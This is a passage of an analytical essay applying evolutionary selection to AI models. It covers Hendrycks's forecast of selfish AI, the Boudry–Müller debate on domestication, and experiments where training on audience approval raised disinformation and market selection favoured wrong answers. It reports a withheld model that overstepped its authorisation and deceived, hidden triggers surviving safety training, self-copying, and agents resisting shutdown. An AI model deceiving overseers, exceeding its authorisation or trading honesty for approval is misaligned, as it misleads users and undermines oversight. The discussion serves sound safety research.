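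The comparison helps show what the decision removed. If the habit of overstepping arose in the later stages of training, a successor built from the base would start without it. If the habit came from the base, the successor may well have it too, and the staff will need to train it out again. OpenAI was still looking for the cause at the end of September. In either case, any changes the staff make because of the failure belong in the transmission term of the Price equation, even though a rejection prompted them.

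OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The report doesn't mention which base model OpenAI used, and the version numbers don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra descends from GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Choices after release

Users can affect a released model by rating its answers or by leaving it for good. They usually rate an answer within seconds, according to whether it pleased them. When they decide to leave, they are judging the whole assistant, and may consider its price, its mistakes and what a friend said about a rival. These judgements can conflict. Someone might give high ratings to an assistant that praises her business plan, then cancel her subscription when the business fails. Laboratories can train on ratings, which changes what the next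 version is like, while departures reduce the number of people using the current one.

OpenAI also influences which models customers choose, because it sets prices and decides which other models to offer. According to its list of releases, GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, the day after the news about Astra. OpenAI advertised it as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price per token. Some customers who leave Astra will therefore switch to another OpenAI model, and OpenAI could slow or speed their departure by changing a price.

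Outside developers, who build products on a company's models, choose differently again. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises startups to match the model to the workload while managing time and cost. A developer may then send routine requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. This lets several models last side by side, much as two bird species can share an island if one eats seeds and the other insects. The guide also covers adjusting prompts to the models. Developers who have spent weeks on that work have a reason to stay with an old model even when a better one appears.

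Companies decide when to retire their models. Weights don't wear out, so a model could run indefinitely if someone paid for the computers. Companies usually retire a model because a newer one does the same work for less. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October 2026, replaced GPT-5.6 Terra at half the cost, according to *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*, a report on the Russian technology site The Geek. In OpenAI's own test on requests designed to provoke errors, with both models using little reasoning effort, the error rate was 16.7 per cent for the new model, down from 53.6 per cent for the old one.

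The new model took over the name Terra and, presumably, many of the old model's customers, so it began with users its own qualities had not attracted. A retired model can also remain influential, since the company can still build on it years later.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience's choices feed back into training. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 separate test items.

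For every training item, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different life stories, said what they thought of both and which they preferred. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model only on the versions the majority preferred and the reasoning it had written before each. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the twenty simulated people had thought.

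The trained models then competed with the original ones on the test items, in front of the simulated audience. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. On average, models trained with text feedback won 53.2 per cent of the contests in sales, 54.0 per cent in elections and 55.0 per cent on social media. Rejection fine-tuning gave slightly smaller gains.

El and Zou also had GPT-4o check the texts for four kinds of harm: misrepresented products, populist rhetoric, disinformation, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Since they checked for disinformation in two of the jobs, there were ten combinations of model and measure, and in nine of them the rate rose under both training methods. Some of the rates:

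| Model and measure | Original | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, populism in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The most striking figure in the paper's summary, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, appears in the fourth row, under text feedback. Disinformation remained uncommon despite this large relative increase. The last row is the exception, because Llama's posts became more accurate. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama under rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama under text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning,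 Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent.

Qwen's sales pitches fit poorly with the idea of a bargain in which a model gives up honesty for success. After rejection fine-tuning, its misrepresentation rate was more than 50 per cent higher, but the fine-tuned model won only 50.08 per cent of contests against the original, which is practically no gain.

The simulated audience is a weakness, since people may not choose as GPT-4o mini does. El and Zou checked one case with real participants, who saw pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants picked the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This supports the claim that the persuasive gains carry over to people, at least in sales, but it doesn't show that people preferred the descriptions with false claims, which were a small minority.

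Whether any of this is selection depends on what we take to be competing. If it is the models, there was no selection, because no model displaced another. Each original model was the only parent of its successors, so in the Price equation the rise in disinformation falls entirely under transmission, and the audience determined the direction of the change.

If we count the texts as individuals, there was plenty of selection, because half of them were discarded. But choosing one text from each pair can at most double the rate of false claims, because the winner can contain one only if at least one of the two texts does. Qwen's posts contained disinformation 1.66 per cent of the time, so the rate among the winners should have been at most 3.32 per cent, even if the audience had always chosen the false version. A model that learned to reproduce the winners exactly would not have exceeded that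 rate. After training, the actual rates were 3.97 and 4.79 per cent.

So the model seems to have gone further than the texts it learned from. Perhaps the winners were more dramatic, the model learned to be more dramatic still, and inflated numbers came with the style. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80. I wouldn't rely much on the gap between 3.32% and 3.97%, which is about seven posts out of 1,024, and the original rate may have been somewhat different on the training articles. The gap under text feedback is about fifteen posts. Text feedback is also the method least like natural selection, because the model learns why the audience liked one version, whereas a finch that survives a drought doesn't learn why its neighbour died.

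The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about training towards audience approval. A test of selection among variants might start with several models that already differed in honesty and copy the ones an audience chose, without training on those choices. It would also need to run for several generations, whereas El and Zou trained each model once. Their result still matters for AI culture because the models became less truthful despite explicit instructions to stay truthful, so a company could get this outcome without anybody wanting it.

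### Three counts of fitness

Defining a model's fitness as its success is ambiguous, because success could mean running in many copies, earning a lot of money, attracting many users or serving as the starting point for later models. Suppose Plain, Middling and Sweet, the three assistants from the last section, which flatter at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, are all on sale at once. Firms run a huge number of copies of Plain to sort invoices, because it is cheap. Banks and hospitals pay a high price for Middling. The laboratory's engineers prefer to build on Sweet because it picks up new skills most easily. They make three successors from it and one from Plain. The figures below are invented.

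| Count | Plain (0.2) | Middling (0.4) | Sweet (0.6) | Average flattery, weighted by the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.34 |
| Revenue | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Successors built | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.50 |

Each count has a different winner. The simple average of the three assistants is 0.40, so in the same laboratory and the same month there is selection against flattery if we count copies, weak selection for it if we count revenue, and strong selection for it if we count successors. People who disagree about whether the market favours flattering AI may be counting different things.

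Running copies of a model leave no descendants. The number of copies also isn't a very good guide to what people experience, because a copy that sorts invoices doesn't talk to people and so can't flatter them. The number of conversations would be a better measure.

The company's owners care about revenue, which pays for new models, but not necessarily for descendants of the model that earned it. In the example, the banks and hospitals that buy Middling are financing three successors to Sweet. A wolf that catches a deer feeds mostly its own pups, whereas a model's earnings go into a common account and managers decide which lineage to spend them on.

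The number of successors is the count that fits Lewontin's conditions, but the numbers are tiny, the count takes months or years to establish, and companies rarely publish which earlier models theirs came from. It also ignores how much the successors are used, so one that serves a hundred million people counts the same as one that a research team uses for a week.

The three counts can differ widely for the same model. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so it had no users or revenue in ChatGPT, and its fitness by those two counts is zero. If OpenAI does build several later models on its base, it will be one of the company's more successful models by the third count. Conversely, a popular model can leave no descendants if the company retires it and starts its replacement from fresh weights.

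The successor count is the right measure for forecasting what future systems will be like, with each successor weighted by its eventual use if possible, but it is nearly useless for assessing how AI systems affect people now.

### Growth and persistence without reproduction

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require parents to do the copying, so a laboratory can do it for these models. A virus can't reproduce by itself either, because it needs the machinery of the cell it infects. Some people are therefore wrong to treat the fact that none of these models reproduces itself as proof that natural selection can't apply to them.

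A harder problem is that many of the choices described above involve no offspring. When customers move from Plain to Sweet, Plain shrinks and Sweet grows, but nothing new comes into being. *The Selfish Machine*, drawing on Godfrey-Smith's scheme, lists this among the marginal cases of natural selection, in which individuals grow at different rates because they differ in fitness but have no clearly defined moments of reproduction. Its examples are empires and human societies. An empire that conquers its neighbours gets bigger, but it would be a strain to say that it had offspring.

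Suppose the three assistants start with equal numbers of users and the laboratory builds nothing new for a year. Plain's users stay constant, Middling's increase by 10 per cent a month and Sweet's by 30 per cent. After twelve months, Sweet has 85 per cent of the users, and the average rate of flattery, weighted by users, has risen from 0.40 to 0.56.

We can describe this with the Price equation by treating each assistant as its own offspring a month later and its growth as its fitness. The weights haven't changed, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise. In Claidière and colleagues' terms, the process is selectional but not replicative.

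But the average rate of flattery can never pass 0.6, because no assistant flatters more than Sweet, and growth and decline only change the proportions of existing assistants. An assistant that flatters at a rate of 0.7 exists only if somebody builds it, and reaching 0.9 by small steps takes a series of new assistants, each built on the last. So selection is cleanest at the stage where markets do most of their choosing, but that stage is also the least able to produce anything new. It affects later models mainly through the laboratory, when managers see Sweet's growth and decide to build on it.

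They may also decide to copy Sweet's manner into another lineage. A rival laboratory that is losing users can train its own assistant to flatter more, and if that works its share may recover. Flattery then spreads without Sweet's lineage growing. *The Selfish Machine* contrasts this horizontal transmission, across lineages in the same generation, with the strictly vertical transmission from parent to offspring in the clearest Darwinian cases, and argues that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. That is right about selection among models but less clearly right about selection among habits, since a habit that moves easily between companies' models may spread faster than any single lineage could carry it.

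### Rainey on AI as a product of human lineages

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes present-day AI systems as showing "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update the systems, which keep the improvements but do not reproduce in the Darwinian sense. Rainey calls this non-Darwinian and compares it to the Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits.

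Whether that is correct depends partly on what we call an individual. If ChatGPT is one individual that OpenAI keeps revising, it has no parents or offspring, but if each release is an individual, earlier releases can be parents of later ones. I think the first description suits what users see and the second suits what happens inside the laboratory, where engineers can develop eight candidates from one model and drop seven of them. This looks like descent, although the engineers arrange it.

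Rainey's larger subject is how new kinds of individual arise. In what biologists call a major transition, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce as parts of one whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. In the best-known cases, separate lineages joined together. He asks whether a transition could instead begin with something a lineage produced from within itself, and calls such cases autogenic.

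Most things that arise within an evolving lineage don't become separate lineages. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the extra copy may take on a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Tools and language have changed the conditions in which people live and have children, but they depend on the people who use them. The exceptions are transmissible cancers, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. Each began in the body cells of a single animal, escaped the controls that normally stop cells multiplying, and now passes from one animal to another. These tumours mutate and undergo natural selection as lineages of their own.

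AI is, for now, a tool that humans made and use. Rainey worries that this familiar status may hide a change in its role. He thinks people could easily overlook a transition in which the new component began as a subordinate product.

Rainey sets out three routes. In the first, AI systems still don't reproduce, but they reshape the conditions in which humans evolve. In the second, AI systems become able to copy themselves, vary and evolve, and then form partnerships with people, as independent organisms sometimes do with each other. In the third, AI becomes part of what children inherit. His example is a society in which every child receives an AI system derived from the ones their parents used, so a family and its AI would pass on their traits together and natural selection could act on the combination. Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and the second and third routes don't yet exist,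 though he points out that parents already hand down devices, subscriptions and settings.

Rainey's remarks on businesses bear more directly on laboratories. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Successful companies grow and unsuccessful ones shrink or close, so competition among them resembles the year in which the three assistants only grew or declined. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a company stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and form a company resembling the old one.

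An accountancy firm could put all its procedures into an AI system and license that system to new offices in other cities. Each office would hire its own staff, and the system would train them and assign their work. If offices descended from this firm resemble it more than they resemble offices descended from its competitors, there is heredity among firms, and market competition could select among lines of firms instead of only making some firms larger. Rainey expects such firms to keep the employees who comply with the system's routines.

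Franchises already do some of this without AI. A hamburger chain copies its manual, recipes and training into each new outlet, and the outlets closely resemble one another. AI would make a difference of degree, since it could also cheaply copy judgements that nobody has managed to write in a manual. Rainey offers no data on whether that is enough to make markets act on firms in a properly Darwinian way.

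Rainey ends with the origin of complex cells. More than a billion years ago, an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium, joined with a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy and has lost most of its genes. He warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they made the AI, since selection on the combined individual would not depend on which part came first. The precedent fits his second route better than the others. Both microbes could reproduce before they joined, and by his account today's AI systems can't.

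## Does selection by people make AI systems docile or selfish?

Selection by people could make AI systems more obliging over time, as it did with dogs, because people mostly keep the systems they like. Hendrycks argues instead that competition will leave the most influential AI agents with no motive to cooperate with people, even if some developers succeed in building kinder ones.

### Hendrycks's forecast

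Hendrycks starts from the premises that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He calls an organism selfish if it spreads its own hereditary information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. Lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Neither animal acts from malice, but a gene that made lions care for every cub would not last long. An AI system that takes over someone's job would often count as selfish in this sense, although nobody gave it selfish aims.

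*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One example is an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors, which leaves people with less control. Such a system might be doing what its developers asked.

Natural selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and sometimes help others who may return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to hold between people and AI systems that surpass them in every respect.

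His argument that competition makes AI systems selfish starts with the rules that companies give their agents. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better when breaking the law is profitable. Companies also save money by checking less. If an agent has written good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions, the company may just ask it for a new campaign, and later give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals have to follow or lose business. Eventually AI systems design their successors, perhaps at a rate of many generations an hour, and those with the loosest constraints improve fastest and drift furthest from their makers' intentions.

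Hendrycks contrasts this with a story about OpenMind, an invented laboratory with trustworthy staff that finds the secret of human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else builds a rival. He considers this highly improbable, but the story shows that his forecast depends on competition. Without rivals, the staff's intentions would shape the AI systems. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could also thwart natural selection.

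### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent based on verbal arguments. Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them.

One argument was that, at least for a while, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most people don't look for ruthlessness in an assistant. The other was that people can offer AI systems contracts with built-in incentives, as employers do with workers they can't constantly watch. In theory, such contracts get the best possible work from an agent that is indifferent to risk, and somewhat less from one that dislikes it. If AI systems stopped working altogether,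 people might stop investing in them.

The second assumption is harder to apply than Cowen suggests, because a contract influences only an agent that wants something. Selection works even if the agent wants nothing, as long as bad behaviour reduces the number of successors.

A rough model with invented numbers can illustrate Hendrycks's claim about weak rules. Suppose an assistant earns 1 unit per task, and one task in a hundred offers a chance to earn 10 more by breaking a rule. If the assistant is caught, its company loses 200 units in fines and cancelled contracts. Over a hundred tasks, a rule-keeper earns 100 units, while a rule-breaker earns an average of 110 minus 200 times the chance of getting caught. The two earn the same when that chance is 5 per cent. At 10 per cent the rule-breaker earns 90, and at 2 per cent it earns 106. If companies built successors in proportion to earnings,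 a 2 per cent chance of getting caught would let the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-keepers grow by 6 per cent a generation, or tenfold in about 40 generations.

A market can favour honest or dishonest assistants, depending on how often people notice a violation and how much they mind. If customers dislike ruthless assistants, as Cowen argues, the penalty for a violation is large. The penalty shrinks if the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Hendrycks's argument depends on violations being hard to notice or lightly penalised when noticed. He gives reasons to expect this but no estimate.

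Lo and Zhao's 2026 model, which compares selection with inherited learning and search, only partly meets Cowen's request. It shows how quickly lineages adapt to whatever makes them grow, but it doesn't include contracts, customers' tastes, or any trait that benefits an AI system while harming people.

### Two senses of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He begins with Lewontin's minimal conditions, which breeding by people also satisfies, but his conclusion about selfishness rests on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions can hold under either natural or artificial selection, but they think predictions about which traits will spread depend crucially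 on which kind of selection is operating.

The main evidence offered that selection need not produce selfishness comes from dogs. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least keep it from breeding. Dogs meet the three conditions for natural selection, since they vary, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more pups than others, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness.

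Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are at best half domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control become feral and are again subject to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich consider present AI systems clearly domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, came from developers' decisions, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes.

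Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Some people have bred fighting dogs for aggression, and an army could similarly select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the outcome of domesticated evolution depends entirely on what the breeders want.

The example of dogs shows that variation, heredity and differences in fitness don't by themselves lead to selfishness. Hendrycks's forecast could still be right, because the example doesn't show that AI companies will be free to breed for what they want. His main worry is that competition will take this freedom away.

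Many of the choices that shape AI systems fall between deliberate breeding and blind selection. Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which a breeder has a trait in mind, from "unconscious" selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without planning to. Users who stay with a flattering assistant because they enjoy its company are selecting unconsciously. Together they control its reproduction, though none of them set out to make AI systems more flattering.

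Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave out instrumental convergence, another argument for expecting selfish AI. According to this argument, a capable system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, so selfish behaviour could arise without any history of selection. Even if their reply to Hendrycks succeeds completely, it removes only the evolutionary reason to expect selfish AI.

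### Aviation, nuclear power and opaque machines

Competition can produce results that no competitor wanted, and Boudry and Friederich accept that this might apply to AI. They reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer, as Hendrycks himself notes. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers care about it and a bad failure can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

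Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by expected deaths per unit of energy, including deaths from accidents and waste, although critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Their prediction that civilian reactors would spread nuclear weapons has a more mixed record. Some countries used civilian help for weapons programmes in the early years, while others got help with peaceful technology in return for not building weapons.

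These examples count against the claim that competition always erodes safety. They are weaker evidence about AI, because airline passengers bear the risk themselves and a crash is impossible to hide. In the rough model above, an unsafe airline's chance of getting caught is close to one and the penalty is enormous. An assistant that slightly misleads its users, or harms people who aren't its customers, faces a much weaker penalty. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that competition improves safety if consumers, regulators and liability laws make safety profitable.

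Boudry and Friederich also discuss two ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. One is that engineers know the specific ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and can test for each, whereas a general AI system can go wrong in countless ways. They grant that this makes regulation harder. But they expect a general system to go through many kinds of test, each set by somebody with some foresight, and see no reason why all this testing would favour selfishness. The weakness of this reply is that even a large number of tests may include none for selfishness.

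The other difference is that nobody fully understands how a deep learning system works, which might make selection blind in effect. Boudry and Friederich answer that this kind of ignorance was normal for most of the history of breeding. Farmers bred animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and plant breeders still use radiation to cause random mutations and then look for useful ones. A farmer who wants more milk can choose the calves of his best cow without knowing why she gives more.

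The farmer's ignorance can still cause harm. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato varieties often turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. People who select for size and flavour can thus get poison as well, even though the selection isn't blind and the potato hasn't become selfish. For AI, such unwanted side effects seem a more immediate danger than an evolved desire for power.

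Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that go feral and compete for survival and resources over many generations. Such systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined such a contest in a walled jungle full of robots, where the winners gain control of a factory that builds their offspring. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that a rogue actor will set up something similar, or that somebody will release a self-copying system by accident.

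### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, three researchers argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that this condition may be closer than it looks. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote the standard book on major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, suggests that such systems could become a "Life 2.0". According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), life has gone through only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years.

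The three biologists and AI researchers treat blind selection as only one kind of selection. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises by itself in an open environment. Boudry, who quotes the paper at length in his essay on the sorcerer's apprentice, considers these the same as his own concepts of domestication and ferality.

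Genetic algorithms, which people have used since the 1960s, belong to the breeder scenario. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying computer programs, illustrates the ecosystem scenario. The programs competed for memory and processing time, and no one specified what they should evolve into. Parasites emerged, then parasites of the parasites, along with deception and arms races. Because Tierra was a closed simulation, it shows what uncontrolled selection can produce among programs, but not whether such selection could begin in the outside world.

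The possible speed of AI evolution is a further reason for concern. In its announcement of the paper, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, lists passing on acquired traits and improving by design as advantages AI systems could have over organisms. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, inherited learning made adaptation several times faster, but their model assumes that learning goes in the right direction. In a breeder scenario, people set the direction through ratings and tests, so AI systems would improve faster at whatever people chose to measure. In an ecosystem, the systems would have to set the direction themselves, and the same advantages would speed up the evolution of whatever traits helped them spread.

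The three researchers also doubt that human-level intelligence is the right threshold to watch. Viruses, for example, cause immense harm without any intelligence. The researchers think the point where AI systems become complex enough to evolve greater complexity may be more critical, and that it could come much earlier.

### Many breeders, early and late

Müller and his co-authors make four objections to the comparison with domestication, and Boudry answers each. The first is that the comparison assumes central control. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights), alter it and pass it on, so hobbyists, companies and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three researchers say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

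Boudry replies that domestication never had central control either. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds through separate choices, many of them unconscious. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so a single selfish type becomes less likely to dominate.

He is right that having many selectors is different from having none. The argument from diversity is weaker, because people with different tastes can share one preference. Owners of guard dogs and lap dogs want different temperaments, but both prefer a dog that costs less to feed. If AI customers all prefer an assistant that is cheaper or needs less supervision, they will all select for that trait, however much they disagree about others.

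The second objection is that later selection can undo earlier selection. A company may choose a docile model, but platforms then favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and criminals favour versions that are good at attacking. Boudry accepts that this can do harm. He compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. In his view the harm comes from human intentions such as making a profit, and calling the product "selfish" adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, breeders chose poodles for their fluffiness, and saying that poodle genes manipulated the breeders would not explain the result any better.

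Much of this second dispute is about words. An addictive assistant that spreads at its users' expense is selfish by Hendrycks's definition, which ignores motives, but not by Boudry's, which requires something like an interest of its own. The assistant spreads for the same reasons under either definition. The choice affects who looks responsible, since "selfish AI" draws attention to the machine and "a product like cigarettes" draws it to the company.

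### A market that favoured wrong answers

An experiment from October 2026 tests whether selection in a market can produce a trait that no participant asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues gave twenty AI agents the same hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

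One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. The other charged nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, the agent produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model write a variation on its prompt for the replacement. In a third, neutral version, they removed two agents at random each round and picked the parents at random too. The agents never learned the rules or their results, so they couldn't plan around them. The researchers ran each version ten times.

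| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for length | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

An agent in the second market that wrote 309 tokens a round would have lost 209 units a round and gone bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, and in eight of the ten runs every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Their prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". But the model needs to write out its working to get a sum like this right. Accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents, so selecting for short answers also favored wrong ones.

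Like the Price equation, the neutral version separates the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting prompts, since any trend in it must come from rewriting or chance. Accuracy in the neutral version rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though with ten runs this could be chance. If it wasn't, the model tended to rewrite prompts in a way that improved accuracy, and selection in the second market overcame that tendency.

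Pilgrim and colleagues say that agents who keep their costs low while giving useless answers resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks described, but the resemblance is slight because the agents gained no power and resisted nothing. The researchers controlled every act of reproduction, so by Boudry's criterion these agents were fully domesticated. The result is better evidence for a smaller claim, that people who control reproduction get the traits they reward, along with any traits linked to them. It also supports the second objection from Müller and his co-authors, because selection among prompts cut accuracy to about a quarter of its starting level without any change to the weights.

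Real customers would stop paying for wrong sums, and the researchers acknowledge that their market is unrealistic. But they point out that in some fields people can't or don't check the answers. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and a market that penalized both errors and length might have produced a reasonable compromise between accuracy and brevity.

### Breeding for intelligence

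Müller and his co-authors' third objection is that people bred domestic animals for traits that don't affect whether humans can control them, such as the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, but will select AI systems for cognitive ability. Humans can control animals because humans have superior cognitive ability, so each successful round of selection would narrow the gap between AI systems and people.

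Dog breeders selected for obedience itself, so the premise is wrong about dogs. The worry about the gap remains, because no one has bred an animal to outthink its owner.

Boudry replies that people have been breeding something of the kind for decades. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. He argues that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and would have to be programmed by developers or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

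Chess programs show that skill at one task can grow enormously without loss of control. But they only choose moves, whereas companies are giving AI agents access to files, accounts and other programs. An agent could also become harder to control without wanting to dominate anybody. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, persisted better than earlier models but overstepped its authorisation. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent.

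Measurement could settle this disagreement, though one withheld model isn't enough to show a trend. If successive models become more capable and overstep their instructions less often on the same tests, that would support Boudry's view. If overstepping rises with capability and developers have to work harder each time to reduce it, that would support the worry about control.

### Deception

The fourth objection is that people can't select for safety if they can't tell a safe system from one that only looks safe. The evidence offered is that language models already deceive competently and that hidden triggers (inputs that set off concealed behaviour) persist under ordinary safety procedures.

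Boudry complains that the three researchers give no reference. He attributes most apparent deception to the way language models continue a text. They learned from stories and arguments by people who lie, so a model continuing a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as one continuing a romance will write declarations of love. For a Darwinian explanation to hold, he argues, deceptive systems would have to leave more successors than honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. He thinks the opposite is happening, because laboratories retrain models that deceive, and newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended.

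Rising scores can't settle this question, because scores would rise whether models became more honest or only better at looking honest during tests. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor, is better evidence for Boudry, but it covers only deception that testers detected.

Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI system could subvert its own domestication by understanding how people are selecting it and hiding its selfishness. But a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This reasoning holds for deliberate deception but not for the kind that evolution produces without intention, such as the misleading pattern on a moth's wings. If a model's slightly misleading answers earn higher ratings, training on those ratings will make it produce more such answers,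 even if it has no aims to hide.

### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong because tests of increasingly complex systems are bound to be "phenotypic". Testers will see how a system behaves but not what produces the behaviour, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures.

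Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. A laboratory that tests it in 10,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the released model then holds 100 million conversations a day, the disaster will happen about a hundred times a day. Testers could look for the triggers instead of sampling at random, but they would have to guess what the triggers are.

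In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that testing will probably be limited to behaviour and that this carries some risk, but he replies that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. The methods are similar, but the scale of a mistake differs. A breeder who misjudges a puppy has one dangerous dog, while a company that misjudges a model releases the same flaw in every copy at once.

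Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training, and that this leverage could help the system gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that this copying allows the change to an ecosystem even though it is not a result of evolution.

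Self-copying by AI systems bears on Boudry's claim that they have lived under total domestication for their entire history. But a copy alone is not a lineage, just as one escaped dog is not a feral population. The copies would also have to persist, differ from one another and leave descendants without anyone's help.

On deception, Boudry responds by asking who benefits. A moth's genes gain from the pattern on its wings because moths that fool predators leave more offspring. A deployed language model gains nothing by misleading a user, since its spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

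This is fair for a single conversation with a finished model, but less fair for the whole process, because companies train on customers' reactions and drop models that customers abandon. El and Zou's experiment showed that an audience's approval can push training towards misleading answers. Boudry's distinction still helps to classify this problem, because such training can make a model misleading without giving it any tendency to protect its own existence.

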